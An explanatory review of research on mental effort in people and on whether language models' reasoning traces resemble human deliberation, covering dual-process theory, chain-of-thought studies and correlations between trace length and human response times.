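Grund, Roelle and Schmid call this premature in their 2026 reply, *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* They argue that asking people how hard they had to work measures how difficult the task was, not how intensely they were thinking. They also point out that theories of motivation predict that more effort goes with better feelings when people take up a task of their own accord, and that it is unclear whether any of the tasks studied were of this kind.

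*Measuring subjective mental effort as an aversive and enjoyable phenomenon* (2025) supports the first objection. In two studies, 902 people read difficult passages and separately rated how much effort the reading demanded and how much they put in. High demand was associated with unpleasant feelings and mental exhaustion, while high investment was associated with pleasant feelings and motivation. The 2024 analysis is good evidence that demanding tasks are frustrating, but it doesn't show that thinking hard is unpleasant in itself.

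### What people save by not thinking

If people avoid mental effort, psychologists still have to explain why. Kahneman argued in 1973 that mental effort is a limited resource that people divide between tasks. This explains why nobody can do two hard sums at once. It explains less well why people hold back when they have nothing else to do, because unused attention can't be saved for later.

People might also avoid mental effort to save energy, literally. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work", based mainly on animal experiments, which says that an animal that can get the same reward in two ways gradually learns to choose the less laborious one. Saving energy is an obvious reason to avoid extra running or climbing. But although the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, hard thinking adds only a little to this, so saving energy is unlikely to be why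 someone would give up a dollar to avoid a few minutes of the 4-back.

A third account relies on opportunity cost, which is what you give up by spending time or computation on one thing instead of another. Someone who is matching letters can't also plan dinner, and the feeling of effort may reflect the value of the activity they are missing. This account builds on Kahneman's idea of limited capacity and explains why using that capacity would feel effortful. It also predicts that a task should feel less effortful when the alternatives are poor, which fits the observation in *Do humans prefer cognitive effort over doing nothing* that people will work hard to escape boredom.

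How much people think depends on the benefits of thinking as well as the effort it takes. In *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, people choosing a film made little effort when all the films were attractive, and more when the options were less appealing and choosing well made a bigger difference. Theorists use the term resource rationality for the best balance between benefits and effort.

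A fourth account is that mental effort comes from departing from habit. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* presents a computer model of this and tests it on the Stroop task, among others. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, which is hard when the word "red" is in green ink because reading is the stronger habit. Effort in the model is how far the probabilities of its responses differ from those that habit alone would produce, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

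Suppose that habit gives "red" a probability of 0.9 and "green" 0.1, while doing the task properly requires the reverse. The cost is then

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.9) ≈ 2.5 bits.

When the word and the ink color match, habit gives the right answer and the penalty is zero. Given a choice between two versions of the task, the model favors the one with fewer conflicts, as people do. This shows that such a penalty is enough to produce demand avoidance, but not that people are avoiding the same penalty.

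### People who look for effort

Some people seem to like thinking hard. Psychologists measure this with a questionnaire on "need for cognition", which includes statements such as "I prefer my life to be filled with puzzles I must solve". In a 1983 experiment, high scorers remembered more of a text's arguments on a surprise memory test, presumably because they had thought more about them while reading. In Westbrook and colleagues' study, people with a higher need for cognition gave up less money to avoid the N-back, though the two measures shared only about 10 percent of their variation.

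Preferences also vary in the demand-selection task. In the large study, people chose the easier pattern 65 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 18 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one person in five chose the harder pattern more than half the time, though some of them must have done so by chance. In *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, where the two options were closer in difficulty, participants were largely indifferent overall, but some preferred the easier option and others the harder one.

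A liking for effort may come partly from experience. In 1979 Eisenberger and colleagues rewarded one group of five rats for running back and forth in an alley five times, and another group of five for doing it once. The first group later worked harder at an unrelated task, pressing a lever. The experiment shows that rewarding effort on one task can lead to more effort on a different task, but not that the rats enjoyed it.

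Michael Inzlicht and colleagues use the term "effort paradox" for the fact that people tend to avoid effort, yet some people sometimes enjoy it. David and colleagues argue that mental effort is unpleasant, and that millions of people enjoy chess despite the effort because its rewards outweigh the unpleasantness. This is hard to test, because a game of chess that took no thought would hardly be worth playing. Whether or not they are right, the evidence points to a common tendency to avoid effort. The tendency varies between people and situations, and a good enough reason can overcome it.

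### A three-part test for miserliness

Elqayam, a psychologist at De Montfort University, points out that the usual view of people as misers depends on a chain of assumptions. Among them are that correct answers require mental resources, that people have these resources, and that they invest just enough and no more. Each of these can fail. The people in De Neys's experiments who got the bat-and-ball problem right at once did not need much deliberation, and the people with little working memory in Rachev's studies may not have had the resources. A thinker is therefore a cognitive miser on a particular task only if three things are true:

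1. The thinker has the ability to do better.
2. The thinker does not use it.
3. The thinker holds back because using it is costly to that thinker.

A wrong answer alone does not show that a person could have done better, left that ability unused, or did so to avoid effort. To show ability, researchers need the same person to succeed under other conditions, such as when more money is at stake. To show that the ability went unused, they need a measure of effort, such as pupil widening, which increases with the difficulty of a task. Speed is not enough, because an expert who answers at once may have had nothing more to work out. To show that the person was avoiding effort, researchers have to change only the demands of the task or the reward and see whether effort changes too. Effort discounting experiments come closest to meeting these requirements, because participants have already practised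 the hard task and turn down real money to avoid it.

The words "to that thinker" exclude people who save effort only because someone else wants them to. If a manager tells a clerk to spend no more than a minute on each letter, the clerk may write worse letters than they could. But the clerk might happily have spent an hour on each, and it's the manager who wants to save time.

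## Do language models have two kinds of thinking?

AI researchers describe a language model's direct answer as System 1, or quick thinking, and its reasoning trace as System 2, or careful thinking. According to the Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), dozens of studies at the frontier of AI use dual-process theories to guide how they improve models.

The psychologists' criteria are harder to meet than a test of speed or length. One kind of thinking must be autonomous, and the other must use working memory and reason from suppositions. There must also be an early default response, which the thinker may override by deliberating on its own initiative.

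### What researchers mean by System 2 in a machine

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, use "System 2 Thinking" as an umbrella term for using extra computation on an answer. They focus on three abilities: using more computation on harder problems, estimating uncertainty, and checking a prediction. They do not claim to have reproduced everything people do when they deliberate.

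A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, spends the same computation on every token. "Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers" describes a network that starts from a random guess at the next token and computes a number, called energy, which is lower the better the guess fits the text so far. The network repeatedly adjusts the guess to reduce the energy until the energy settles. Extra computation improved this network's results on language tasks by 29 percent more than it improved a standard transformer's.

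This is a harmless umbrella term for methods that trade time for accuracy. But it describes only how much computation a method uses, so it would also cover a weather forecast that runs for longer. Whether models have two kinds of thinking depends on what the extra computation does.

Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint*, argue that prompting a model to think step by step just makes it produce the sort of text that accompanies worked solutions in its training data, with each line making a plausible next line more probable. They suspect that the result, though it looks like deliberation, is "a sophisticated form of System 1 pattern matching". Their example is a model that adds three-digit numbers by imitating the carrying steps it has seen. They say it would probably fail at arithmetic in a completely unfamiliar notation, because it couldn't work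 out the rules for itself.

They ran no experiments, so this is only a prediction. Their point about copying also applies to people. Frederick's example of System 2 is working out a square root by a known procedure, which means following steps that somebody else devised.

Sun (2024), in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, also places language models on the intuitive side. Regardless of speed, Sun separates approximate processes, which draw on statistical patterns, from precise ones that manipulate symbols. Sun argues that language models resemble human intuition even in their mistakes. One model, like people, reasoned more accurately when the correct conclusion was also believable. In 74.5 percent of cases, another correctly judged what someone with a false belief would think, compared with 82.7 percent for people.

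Riedmiller's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, makes a similar distinction using complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. Neural networks make fast, approximate inferences and symbolic systems make slow, accurate ones, and Riedmiller argues that intelligent behaviour under limited resources requires both. The argument is about trading accuracy against time and memory, so it could hold even for models that no longer make the errors in formal reasoning that prompted the thesis.

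Sun and Riedmiller both conclude that a language model needs to be paired with a symbolic system. Its reasoning trace might already be such a system, because although the network works with approximate patterns, the words it writes are symbols that every later pass can read back exactly.

### Errors that came and went

Trick questions show why a quick answer is a poor stand-in for System 1. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, wrote 150 new puzzles in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, because the models had probably met the published ones in training. One was a version of the lily-pad problem in which bats fill a cave in 60 days, so that 59 is right and 30 is tempting. The researchers compared ten OpenAI models with 455 people. These are the results for people and four of the models:

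| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The earliest models gave answers such as "a lot". Larger models understood the questions better but gave the intuitive wrong answer more often than people did. The ChatGPT models mostly avoided this mistake.

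ChatGPT nearly always wrote out its steps, which looks like System 2 at work. But when the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, it stopped writing them out and did almost as well. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy stayed about the same, and ChatGPT-4's fell only from 95 to 88 percent. De Neys similarly found that people who solve such puzzles often have the right answer from the start. So exclusivity fails for these models too.

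Practice may explain some of this. GPT-3-davinci-003 solved none of the puzzles built like the bat-and-ball problem, but it solved 78 percent of them when the researchers put 30 solved examples before each one. The examples all had the same structure, so the model only needed to subtract the known price from the total and halve the result. A correct quick answer can therefore come from a narrow habit. The pattern also appeared outside arithmetic. Asked questions like how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah), GPT-3-davinci-003 missed the false assumption 72 percent of the time, while ChatGPT-4 caught it 88 percent of the time.

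Hagendorff and colleagues argue that the older models' tempting answers must have come from a System-1-like process, because these models could deliberate only in writing. A person who says 30 days, by contrast, might have thought hard and still got it wrong.

### Answers without scratch paper

Language models sometimes reason even when told not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 models with downloadable weights to give only a final answer, without working. On school and competition maths, 43 percent of the replies were longer than 16 tokens. A language model used to check the replies detected a reasoning step in about two thirds of these long ones and in at most 1 percent of the short ones. When the instruction forbade working "under any circumstances", a third of the replies were still long.

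To prevent written reasoning, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens. They call this a forced answer. On the competition questions that models had answered at length, forced answers were right 17.7 percent of the time, compared with 38.0 percent for the long replies and 46.9 percent for full chains of thought.

The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that they ran with its reasoning mode switched off. It still replied at length to 79 percent of the competition questions. Chain of thought added only 2.7 points to its accuracy compared with the answers it gave on request, but 16.0 points compared with forced answers. If long replies are about as good as chains of thought, and short ones about as good as forced answers, the gain over requested answers should be

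16.0 × (1 − 0.79) ≈ 3.4 points.

This is close to 2.7, so reasoning the model was not supposed to do explains most of the difference. Much earlier research has the same problem, since 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to stop models from reasoning in their "direct" answers. Users can no longer switch reasoning off in the current flagship models of three leading developers.

These results fit poorly with the usual mapping, because they make the reasoning trace look autonomous. A single pass through the network easily meets the definition of autonomous, since it runs to the end whatever the question. But models also write out their working when told not to, a little like a fluent reader who can't help reading a shop sign. One could reply that the instruction expresses only the user's aim, and that training has given the model a stronger tendency to produce correct answers, which reasoning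 helps it do.

Working memory fits better. Forcing a model to answer without writing out its steps lowers its accuracy, much as holding digits in memory occupies a person's attention and lowers theirs. The psychologists' test also requires answers to shift towards a particular default, and ChatGPT-4's answers did. When it could not write out its steps, its tempting wrong answers rose from none to 10 percent, which accounts for the drop in correct answers.

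The comparison is flawed because a memory load need not shorten the time a person has to think, whereas cutting off a trace removes both the notes and the passes through the network that would have produced them. An experimenter could separate the two effects by letting the model write the same number of meaningless tokens in place of the trace. The resources also differ in capacity, since a model's input can hold many thousands of words and human working memory only a few items.

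### A reading that changes along the trace

If someone says that some students passed, you will probably infer that not all did, although the sentence would still be true if all had. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, used this difference between the everyday and literal readings to look for defaults in 47 reasoning models. They kept each model's weights fixed, varied only how much it reasoned, and recorded which reading it chose.

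Reasoning made Qwen3-8B, a small open model, use the everyday reading of "some" ("not all") 28.2 points less often and that of "or" ("not both") 36.4 points less often. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the drops were 51.3 and 46.5 points. Of the 40 open models, 30 read at least one of the two words significantly more literally with reasoning, while four became less literal. GPT-5 also became more literal at high reasoning effort.

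There were exceptions among the other closed models and the newest open ones. Reasoning made DeepSeek-V4 choose the everyday reading of "some" more often. It had the same effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a yes-or-no format, but not when the model had three options. Reasoning also improved Qwen3-8B's score on figurative language by 10.7 points, so it did not make models literal about everything.

The researchers then cut the traces off at successive points and made the model answer from what it had written so far, much like two-response experiments with people. With no trace, Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading of "some" 35.8 percent of the time. This rose to 52.0 percent after 128 tokens and fell to 1.1 percent by the end. In 67.4 percent of traces, the model gave the everyday reading at some early point and the literal one at the end.

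This looks very much like a default that deliberation overrides, with two reservations. A forced answer shows what the model would say if it stopped there, not whether it had already settled on an answer. The everyday reading was also more common after 128 tokens than after none, so early reasoning strengthened the answer that the model later rejected. Qwen3-32B showed the later fall without the early rise.

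When a model has a default, it may differ from the human one. Adults who reject "Some elephants are mammals" because all elephants are mammals take longer to answer than those who accept it. They also reject it less often under time pressure or a memory load. Psychologists dispute these results, but the results suggest that people need effort to reach the everyday reading of "some" as "some but not all". In most of the models, extra reasoning led instead to the literal reading, "some and possibly all".

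Training can also change the answer a model gives without reasoning. When answering without reasoning, the open model OLMo-3 chose the everyday reading of "some" 75.6 percent of the time before its developers trained it on reasoning traces, and 39.7 percent afterwards. At a later stage of training, reasoning still lowered that rate by 32.1 points, but by the end of training it lowered it by only 2.6. The model had learned to give immediately the answer it previously needed a trace to reach. Other models changed at different stages, and one became less literal after learning from reasoning traces, so this pattern does not hold for all models.

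To override an answer, a model also needs some way to backtrack. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) identifies a pattern linked to backtracking in an ordinary language model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text). Adding this pattern to a reasoning model's activations made that model backtrack more, but adding it to the ordinary model had no such effect. The ordinary model already contained something that training could turn into backtracking, but did not use it that way.

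There is less evidence about suppositions. Models can check what a question takes for granted. GPT-3-davinci-003 spotted 18 percent of the false assumptions in questions like the one about Moses, and 54 percent when Hagendorff and colleagues told it to look for them. But cognitive decoupling also requires that beliefs do not interfere with the reasoning. The model in Sun's example did not meet this requirement, because it did better when the right conclusion was believable. A fair test would repeat the belief-bias experiments on one model with and without a written reasoning trace, to see whether the trace reduces the bias.

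### Training a style and nudging a shopper

In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) tried to train models in both kinds of thinking. They assembled 2,000 questions about everyday judgements, such as whether you find it hard to move on from the first travel deal you see. Each question came with an intuitive answer and a considered one. GPT-4o wrote most of these answers from an expert's examples. The researchers made the two kinds of answer about equally long, at 82 and 84 tokens on average, so that models would not learn to prefer longer answers.

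They then trained Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to favour one style or the other. Favouring considered answers raised its accuracy on simple arithmetic problems from 82.5 to 89.9 percent, and favouring intuitive ones lowered it to 80.8. On one set of commonsense questions, the considered style lowered accuracy from 67.6 to 60.9 percent and the intuitive style raised it to 68.2. That loss almost disappeared under a different training method, so the evidence that intuition helps on commonsense questions is weak.

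Seven further models, trained on mixtures of the two styles, showed accuracy changing smoothly from one extreme to the other. This suggests a single scale, but two separate styles could produce the same line. Suppose a model gives considered answers half the time and intuitive ones the other half. Its average accuracy on the arithmetic problems would then be

0.5 × 89.9 + 0.5 × 80.8 ≈ 85.4 percent,

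which is exactly halfway. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to look at whether individual answers fall into two groups. Both kinds of training answer were also written out at the same length, so the experiment trained a manner of answering more than an amount of thinking.

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, used the mapping to predict how AI agents that operate software would respond to the design of an online shop. They sent 3,600 agents, built on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to buy groceries from a mock website. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories. For some agents the shop preselected one product, and for others it marked one as having the highest customer satisfaction.

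Theorists of nudging usually hold that preselection works on automatic thinking, and that information about other customers works on reflection. Reasoning should therefore help agents resist preselection but make them pay more attention to ratings. On average, agents with high reasoning kept the preselected product less often than agents with reasoning off (86 percent of the time, compared with 92) and chose the highly rated product slightly more often (98 percent, compared with 96). Without any nudge, the figure was about 50 percent.

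The ratings result supports the theory less than it seems to. Agents with reasoning off already followed the ratings almost every time, so following them evidently takes little reflection. It is also sensible for a shopper who knows little else about two cartons of milk. The preselection result is stronger evidence, but it varied widely between models. High reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of the preselected product from 84 to 48 percent, but had a weaker effect on a smaller model in the same family.

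Halimeh and colleagues call the parallel with people functional, meaning that it concerns how the models' behaviour changes with the reasoning setting, not what happens inside them. Even so, the parallel is odd, because the models fit the theory better than people do. In the human experiment that the researchers adapted, how much shoppers liked thinking had only weak and inconsistent effects on how far nudges swayed them.

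### What starts the reasoning

A person decides when to think harder, whereas a user or developer often decides for a model through the effort setting. Halimeh and colleagues write that language models do not move between modes on their own in the way people do. Ariel and colleagues' results qualify this, because the odds of a long reply rose by a factor of 1.11 for every 10 points of question difficulty. They measured difficulty as the percentage of other models' forced answers to the question that were wrong. The odds of a long reply were therefore 1.11⁶ ≈ 1.9 times as high for a question that 80 percent of the other models got wrong as for one that 20 percent got wrong.

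The effect is modest, and a few of the models did not show it. But the instruction to give only the answer was the same for easy and hard questions, so the difference must come from how the models responded to the questions. Whether models also write longer traces for problems that take people longer is a separate question.

Models also avoid a circularity that De Neys found in many theories of deliberation, which require people to have the considered answer before they can tell that they should look for it. Whether a model's next token begins a calculation or states an answer depends on one pass through the network, and that pass doesn't need the calculation's result.

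*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) formalises this by treating thoughts as actions a model can take before it answers. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more probable, so it can lead a single model to think first, without a separate controller. Whether it does depends heavily on how the model behaves before this training starts.

### Does one network rule out two systems?

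A natural objection to applying dual-process theory to language models is that a model produces direct answers and reasoning traces with the same weights and the same operation. The objection succeeds if two kinds of thinking require two sets of machinery, as Evans and Stanovich believe they do in the brain.

Shao and Cheng's complaint that a reasoning trace is only sophisticated System 1 has much less force on Frankish's view that System 2 is a virtual system made of intuitive steps. A reasoning model does something close to Frankish's example of long division on paper, with the trace holding the intermediate results. On his view, the complaint would also be true of human deliberation, so it would no longer distinguish models from people.

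Giving each system its own model has not helped much either. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (2025) coupled two models, one for each system, that exchanged internal signals instead of words. The pair did best when trained together. But a single network with the same budget for these signals narrowed the gap and sometimes closed it, and the researchers concluded that the paired design was mostly an inefficient way to add computation.

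Even with shared weights, reasoning models do not all work in the same way. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tested how much of a reasoning model's advantage could be recovered by adjusting an ordinary language model's activations to steer it towards particular reasoning behaviours. Steering worked well as a substitute for reinforcement learning, which suggests that this training mostly teaches models when to use abilities they already have. Steering fell short for models trained to imitate another model's traces, and that training seems to have created or substantially changed the reasoning mechanisms. Models that write similar traces can therefore have learned to do so in different ways.

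## Do models work longest on the problems that take people longest?

People usually take longer on harder problems, so their response times measure difficulty independently of any language model. If a reasoning trace is a model's counterpart to deliberation, the problems that take people longest should also produce the longest traces. Researchers test this with cross-item alignment, the correlation across a set of problems between the length of a model's trace and the time people take.

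### The original experiment

Andrea de Varda and Evelina Fedorenko of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with three colleagues, made the best-known comparison in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). They gave people and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 the same problems, of seven kinds:

- arithmetic in digits
- arithmetic in words
- syllogisms, in which a conclusion may or may not follow from two premises
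- a second set of logic problems, about whether statements are consistent
- relational problems, such as working out who is tallest from statements about pairs of people
- intuitive problems, which ask for a judgment about causes in a short story
- ARC puzzles, which show pairs of coloured grids and ask people to infer the change from one grid to the other and apply it to a new one

The researchers timed people to the millisecond. For the model they counted reasoning tokens, because, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains, a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the effort the problem takes. De Varda (2025) summarised the results in three correlations:

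| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Problems within one task (average of the seven tasks) | 0.57 |
| The average for each task, across the seven tasks | 0.97 |
| Single problems from all the tasks together | 0.92 |

Both people and the model spent the least effort on arithmetic and the most on the ARC puzzles. Five other reasoning models with downloadable weights gave similar results.

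Fedorenko found the match striking because the people who build these models want correct answers and don't care whether the models reach them as people do. Much of the match may come from the problems themselves, since adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two for both people and models. Some may also come from the human writing the models learned from before they learned to reason, in which harder problems tend to have longer solutions.

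### What each correlation shows

Within a typical task, trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times (the squared correlation, 0.57² ≈ 0.32). The correlation was much lower on some tasks. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, quotes the original figures of 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relational problems, and the latter corresponds to only 7 percent of the variation.

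The within-task figure is still the most informative of the three, because problems of the same kind look alike and differ mainly in how hard they are. The main confound to rule out is question length, since a longer question takes people longer to read and may also give a model more to write about. In Arthur's own experiment, question length correlated with people's response times at 0.67, so Arthur removed its influence before comparing people with models.

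The correlation of 0.97 comes from only seven points, one for each task. It shows that both people and the model work longer on grid puzzles than on sums, but anything else that increases from the sums to the puzzles would also correlate with people's times. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) left out ARC, tested two other models on the remaining six tasks, and found a correlation of about 0.89.

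The figure of 0.92 sounds like strong evidence about single problems, but it mixes the other two. Suppose that seven eighths of the variation in both measures lies between tasks and one eighth lies within them. The correlation over all the problems would then be

7/8 × 0.97 + 1/8 × 0.57 ≈ 0.92.

If trace length and response time were uncorrelated within every task, the pooled correlation would still be 7/8 × 0.97 ≈ 0.85. A model can therefore have a high pooled correlation even if its trace lengths don't predict which of two syllogisms people find harder.

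The three figures also don't measure the total amount of work. If a model wrote ten times as many tokens on every problem, each correlation would stay the same. Alignment shows that a model ranks problems roughly as people do and spaces them out in a similar way, but it could still waste most of its tokens. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports a test that measured amounts. Most of the ten reasoning models in it wrote more on harder versions of a task. But when the researchers joined two problems into one question, no model's effort matched the sum of its effort on each separately.

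Nor does alignment reveal whether a model stops when a person would give up, which depends on how both behave when they fail.

### Do the traces do any work?

Three letters to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published the experiment, criticised it in early 2026, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, object that a correlation cannot establish the causal link the argument assumes. If models write more on hard problems because they need to, changing how much they write should change how often they are right. They varied the effort setting of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and found negligible effects on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found that the model wrote long traces for problems as trivial as "2 + 2 =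 ?". They concluded that trace length may reflect wordiness learned in training rather than an adjustment to how much work a problem needs.

De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and get longer as arithmetic gets more complex. On this view, "2 + 2" shows only that a model writes some minimum amount whatever the question. This is a fair defense of the alignment between trace length and human solving time, because adding a fixed minimum to every trace doesn't change how the problems rank. But it doesn't show that the minimum is useful, which matters for efficiency.

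The stable accuracy is weak evidence about whether trace length matters, because the traces may have stayed about the same length. When Hu and Wang tried the effort setting on the same model, it hardly changed trace length on arithmetic and changed it only modestly elsewhere. Averages can also hide an effect on the few problems that need the extra work. Arthur compared low and high effort in the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 160 problems that involved choosing the better explanation of an event. Overall accuracy rose only from 82.5 to 86.3 percent, but on the 52 problems that people found hardest, it rose from 53.8 to 69.2 percent, or eight more correct answers.

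### Does a trace record the work?

In another of the letters, Yueqing Hu, first author of *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, objects that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", meaning text that helps the model produce its next words but doesn't faithfully describe the computation behind its answer. Counting the trace's tokens might then measure the scaffolding rather than how much thinking the answer took.

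De Varda and colleagues replied that traces need not be faithful to account for the effort of human thinking. People's spoken accounts of their reasoning are not transparent either. Wason and Evans found that people justified whichever solution the experimenters had given them. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and that the real computation probably does not take place in language.

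This reply addresses worries about a trace's content better than worries about its length, because a model may keep writing after it has finished the work. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained probes, small programs that read a network's internal activity, to detect when a model had settled on its answer. They report in *Reasoning Theater* that models often keep writing after that point, and that stopping them early saved up to 68 percent of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study of mathematics questions in which 30 to 60 percent of the steps had minimal causal impact on the answer.

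Unnecessary text would not affect the correlation between trace length and people's times if it made up the same proportion of every trace. Goodfire found that the amount varies with the difficulty of the task, so it could make the correlation look stronger or weaker than it is. Researchers could settle whether it does by counting only the tokens up to the point where the probe detects an answer, and correlating that count with people's times.

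### The bird and the car

Two systems can show similar patterns of behaviour without sharing a mechanism. Marin Dujmović compared people and reasoning models to a bird and a car, which both take longer over a longer journey. That similarity doesn't show how either one moves.

Dujmović had earlier made the general case with Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, several of whom were also behind the Vankov letter. In *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, they complain that researchers who compare neural networks with people often give little thought to severe testing. A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. A correlation across task averages is not a severe test, because a model that worked nothing like a person could easily pass it.

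De Varda and colleagues replied that the alignment is real and needs explaining. They placed it at the rational level, not the algorithmic one, meaning that people and models divide their effort in similar ways because they face similar problems, though they may go through quite different steps. This concedes Dujmović's main point. It also means that the experiment cannot show whether models have two kinds of thinking. For example, a calculator program that adds numbers column by column needs more steps for longer numbers, but it has no default answer and no step for deciding whether to check one.

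### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang thought that both sides had treated alignment as either present or absent, and asked whether it changes with the amount of reasoning. They gave gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b the six tasks at low, medium and high effort. The setting made almost no difference. Average alignment within tasks, on a transformed scale suited to comparing correlations, was 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. More reasoning did not make the traces match human times better, and the match did not peak at medium effort, as it might have if models think too little at the low setting and too much at the high one.

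Hu and Wang tested the differences with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if the setting matters with how probable they are if it doesn't. The factors were between 0.41 and 0.43, so the data were about 2.4 times as probable if the setting doesn't matter. By the usual convention, a factor must be below one third to count as even moderate evidence of no effect. They acknowledge that the tests are inconclusive, and they rely more on how close the averages are.

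A more serious weakness is that the effort setting barely changed the length of the traces. Hu and Wang write that if it fails to do so, "an effort-invariant alignment result is uninformative". On arithmetic, the average trace was about the same length at high effort as at low (a ratio of about 1.0). Arithmetic in digits and in words makes up four of the twelve combinations of model and task in the Bayesian tests, so a third of the comparisons had essentially no change in trace length whose effect could be measured. The differences between effort levels were larger on the second set of logic problems and on the relational problems, though still small compared with the differences between tasks.

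They interpret this as a discovery about the setting, which they think works as a ceiling on the length of a trace and not as a dial that controls it. But a working dial could give the same result. Hu and Wang correlate the logarithms of trace length and response time. If high effort multiplied every trace by three, then for a trace of *C* tokens,

log(3*C*) = log 3 + log *C*.

Adding the same constant to every trace length would not change the correlation. Hu and Wang argue that a merely coincidental match between people and models should disappear after an intervention on the model. But a coincidental match would remain after this intervention, as would one caused by wordiness. Only a setting that lengthens some traces more than others can test the claim.

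Arthur's comparison of low and high effort is better evidence for their conclusion, because there the setting did change accuracy on the hardest problems. Alignment with people's times was 0.34 at low effort and 0.30 at high, a difference well within chance.

### What 47 out of 48 means

To test whether longer traces are merely wordier, Hu and Wang compared pairs of arithmetic problems that differ in one respect. They predicted longer traces for subtraction than for addition, for sums with carrying than for sums without, for three numbers than for two, and for two-digit numbers than for one-digit ones. Testing these four predictions with two formats, two models and three effort settings gave 48 comparisons. The harder kind of problem produced longer traces in 47 of them, and the other showed practically no difference.

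The total of 48 overstates the evidence. All the predictions are about arithmetic, where the setting did not change trace length, so the three settings come close to testing the same 16 predictions three times. Nearly all of the 16 held, which counts against the idea that the models write at length regardless of the problem. It is weaker evidence that they resemble people, because almost any step-by-step method of doing sums would take longer with three numbers than with two.

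People took reliably longer over sums with carrying when the numbers were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. In gpt-oss-120b, carrying reliably lengthened the traces for sums in digits at every setting, while for sums in words the two models together showed no reliable effect. The smaller model did not reproduce the pattern as well. A program that adds column by column would not obviously behave like this, so it is the kind of detail to check in a severe test. But an effect that is reliable in one format and not in the other does not establish that the effect differs between formats. Hu and Wang would have to test that difference directly, in people and in models.

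### Learning effort by imitation

Developers often make a cheaper reasoning model by distillation, training one model, the student, on traces written by a stronger one, the teacher. In an earlier study by Hu, Wang and three colleagues, the students learned to write long traces like their teachers', but average alignment with people's times fell from 0.64 to 0.34, or from about 41 percent of variation shared to about 12 percent.

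Hu and Wang conclude that models learn to divide their effort in a human-like way through reinforcement learning. Imitation may teach a student model what a reasoning trace looks like without teaching it when more work would help. This distinction is consistent with the steering experiments in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, where reinforcement learning and imitation also had different effects.

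Size could explain part of the drop, since a student is usually smaller than its teacher. Hu and Wang found that the larger of their two models matched people better on arithmetic, but Arthur found that size did not predict alignment. The cleanest test would be to train copies of the same student by both methods. A model can show some alignment without reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Arthur included DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model from which DeepSeek made R1, and told it to think step by step. Its alignment was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for R1, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance with 160 problems.

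Hu and Wang argue that training fixes how a model divides its effort, much as practice fixes an expert's way of working, and that changing a setting afterwards does little to alter it. Evans and Stanovich count skills practised until they become automatic as Type 1. If Hu and Wang are right, the reasoning trace might resemble deliberation, while the choice of how much to write would be closer to intuition.

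### Choosing the better explanation

A model might align with people by learning to write more on kinds of problem that tend to be hard, such as some forms of syllogism. To avoid this, Arthur used abductive reasoning problems, which involve finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence, because their form gives no obvious clue to their difficulty.

Arthur gave 160 problems to seven reasoning models and divided the same problems among 120 people, so that each person solved 40. The task was to choose the better of two explanations for a story. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in front of everyone. People chose the better explanation 79 percent of the time, and the reasoning models between 82.5 and 89 percent.

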